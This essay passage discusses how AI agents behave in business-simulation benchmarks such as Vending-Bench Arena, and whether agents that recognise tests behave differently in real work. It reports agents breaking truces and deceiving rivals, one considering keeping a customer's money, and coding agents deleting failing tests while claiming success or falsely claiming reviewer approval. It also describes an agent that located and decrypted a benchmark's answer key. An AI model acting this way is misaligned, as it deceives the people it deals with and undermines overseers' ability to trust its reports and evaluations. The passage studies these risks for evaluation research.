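The cartels and broken truces in Vending-Bench Arena are alarming only if they indicate how agents would run real businesses. Fable 5 often excused its conduct on the grounds that nothing was real, and in one case it considered keeping a customer's money "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". On this view, an agent that correctly believes it is in a game harms nobody by playing hard, and the Arena measures how agents play games.

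Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs rejects this reassurance. According to a summary by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, he argues that people can tell a video game from reality, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a benchmark from real operations. If they can't, an agent may behave in a real company as it did in the game. The hacking tests that reached real systems show that a test does not always end where people think it does.

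When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published the games in which Opus 5 broke 11 truces. In one case, according to TechFeed, it left Kimi K3 unaware for a week that their agreement was over, while both of Kimi's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 may be honest and have broken the truces because it took the Arena for a game. Or it may have behaved well in Anthropic's audits because it recognised them as tests of honesty. Both explanations assume that the model recognised a test, but the first suggests it would treat a real supplier honestly, and the second suggests it might not.

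The disagreement comes down largely to one number, the share *e* of real work that an agent mistakes for a test or a game. If its rate of misconduct is *g* when it believes it is in a game and *h* when it believes the work is real, then its rate in real work is

*e* · *g* + (1 − *e*) · *h*

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 50% of the tasks it takes for games (*g*) and 1% of those it takes for real (*h*). If it mistakes one real task in a thousand for a game, its misconduct rate in real tasks is 1.05%, barely above *h*. If it mistakes 4% of them, the rate is about 3%, and two thirds of the misconduct comes from the tasks it mistook for games. Such mistakes may become more common as tests become more realistic. Real work can also look staged, as when customers at Anthropic's shop ordered metal cubes as a joke, and an agent that can't tell the difference will act on a guess. Latent Space, a podcast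 that interviewed Petersson and Backlund, suggests that evaluation awareness may become the AI version of the question "are we living in a simulation?"

Developers could estimate *e* by searching their own records of agents' reasoning during real work for signs that the agents believed they were being tested. This would miss suspicions that the agents never wrote down, which tools for reading internal activity would help detect. Comparing models would provide further evidence. If the models that cheat most in simulated businesses also misbehave most in real work, and general ability doesn't explain the pattern, then conduct in the simulations is a useful warning whether or not the agents believe they are being tested. If the two rankings are unrelated, the reassuring view is right about the models tested.

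Data on how agents behave outside tests is beginning to appear. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading oversight in about 2% of them and of misrepresenting success in about another 2%. In one session, an agent said it had converted a project's tests when it had deleted one that kept failing. Agents also falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. These rates can't be compared directly with the 34% from the honeypot, because every honeypot run offers a chance to cheat and not every real session does. With enough data, however, the ranking of models in the honeypot can be compared with their ranking in real sessions. Telling a model with a 2% rate from one with a 4% rate takes about 1,140 sessions of each, so a collection of this size could compare about seven models.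 The sessions are all programming, though, and the models that lie about test files may not be the ones that lie to suppliers.

### Contamination and tuning to public benchmarks

*Contamination* means that material from a test has got into a model's training data or, for an agent with internet access, into what it can look up. If the test is a list of questions, a contaminated model may simply know the answers. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions about obscure facts that agents have to find on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had come across leaked answers to nine of the questions. On two others, the agent failed to find the answer by ordinary searching, began to suspect that it was being tested, worked out which benchmark it was in, found the benchmark's code and decrypted the answer key. These eleven questions are less than 1% of the total, so the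 score barely moved. But the benchmark's designers had relied on encryption to prevent contamination, and encryption gives little protection against an agent that can write a decryption program.

A contest has no answer key, but advice on how to play it can leak. For example, any later model that had read how Andon Labs estimated good human play in Vending-Bench 2 could use it to decide which product to sell and how hard to bargain. The agents can also search the internet for suppliers during a run, so a designer has to make sure those searches don't lead to the benchmark's own page.

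Developers may also train for a benchmark deliberately. They can build a copy of the simulator, practise against similar opponents and keep whatever raises the score. As with the small negotiating agent that learned to exploit one large model, this needs no leaked data, and outsiders could easily mistake it for progress.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat the problem as a game between a benchmark's designer and an AI laboratory. The designer announces how much each item counts. The laboratory then decides where to spend its effort, weighing the expected gain in score against the cost and against the risk that the effort won't show up in the result. Knowing this, the designer chooses the weights that do society the most good. For a single item, the best weight is

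*v** = *x* · *w* / (*x* + *r* · *s*)

Here *w* is the item's value to society, *x* is how readily effort improves it, *s* is the variance of the score due to luck, and *r* is the laboratory's dislike of risk. When all four equal 1, the best weight is 0.5. If the designer cuts the variance to a quarter, the best weight rises to 0.8. Four times as many test runs would achieve that cut if all the luck came from the runs, but Haupt and colleagues also count luck in training, which more testing can't remove.

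In the simplest version with several items, where each kind of effort improves only one item, an item with no weight gets no effort. Honesty has no weight in the Vending-Bench 2 score, so a developer can raise the score by making its agent better at bargaining, but only the risk of bad publicity gives it a reason to stop the agent from inventing quotes. Adding honesty to the score would change that, but honesty is harder to measure, and the formula gives less weight to a noisy item. An agent that recognises the test could also learn to be honest only during the test.

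The formula gives no weight to skills without value outside the test, such as knowing that one simulated supplier always gives in at the third email. Designers of contests can't apply this advice directly, because a bank balance doesn't show how much of the money came from such tricks. A private variant with different suppliers gives a rough estimate. Haupt and colleagues tried their method on lists of questions, with small models, so their numbers don't carry over to contests. Still, it is suggestive that for about half of the questions, training on example answers took fewer resources than any other way of raising the score. The equivalent for a contest would be to train on transcripts of its best runs. A benchmark that publishes full transcripts so that outsiders can check its agents' conduct also supplies that training material.
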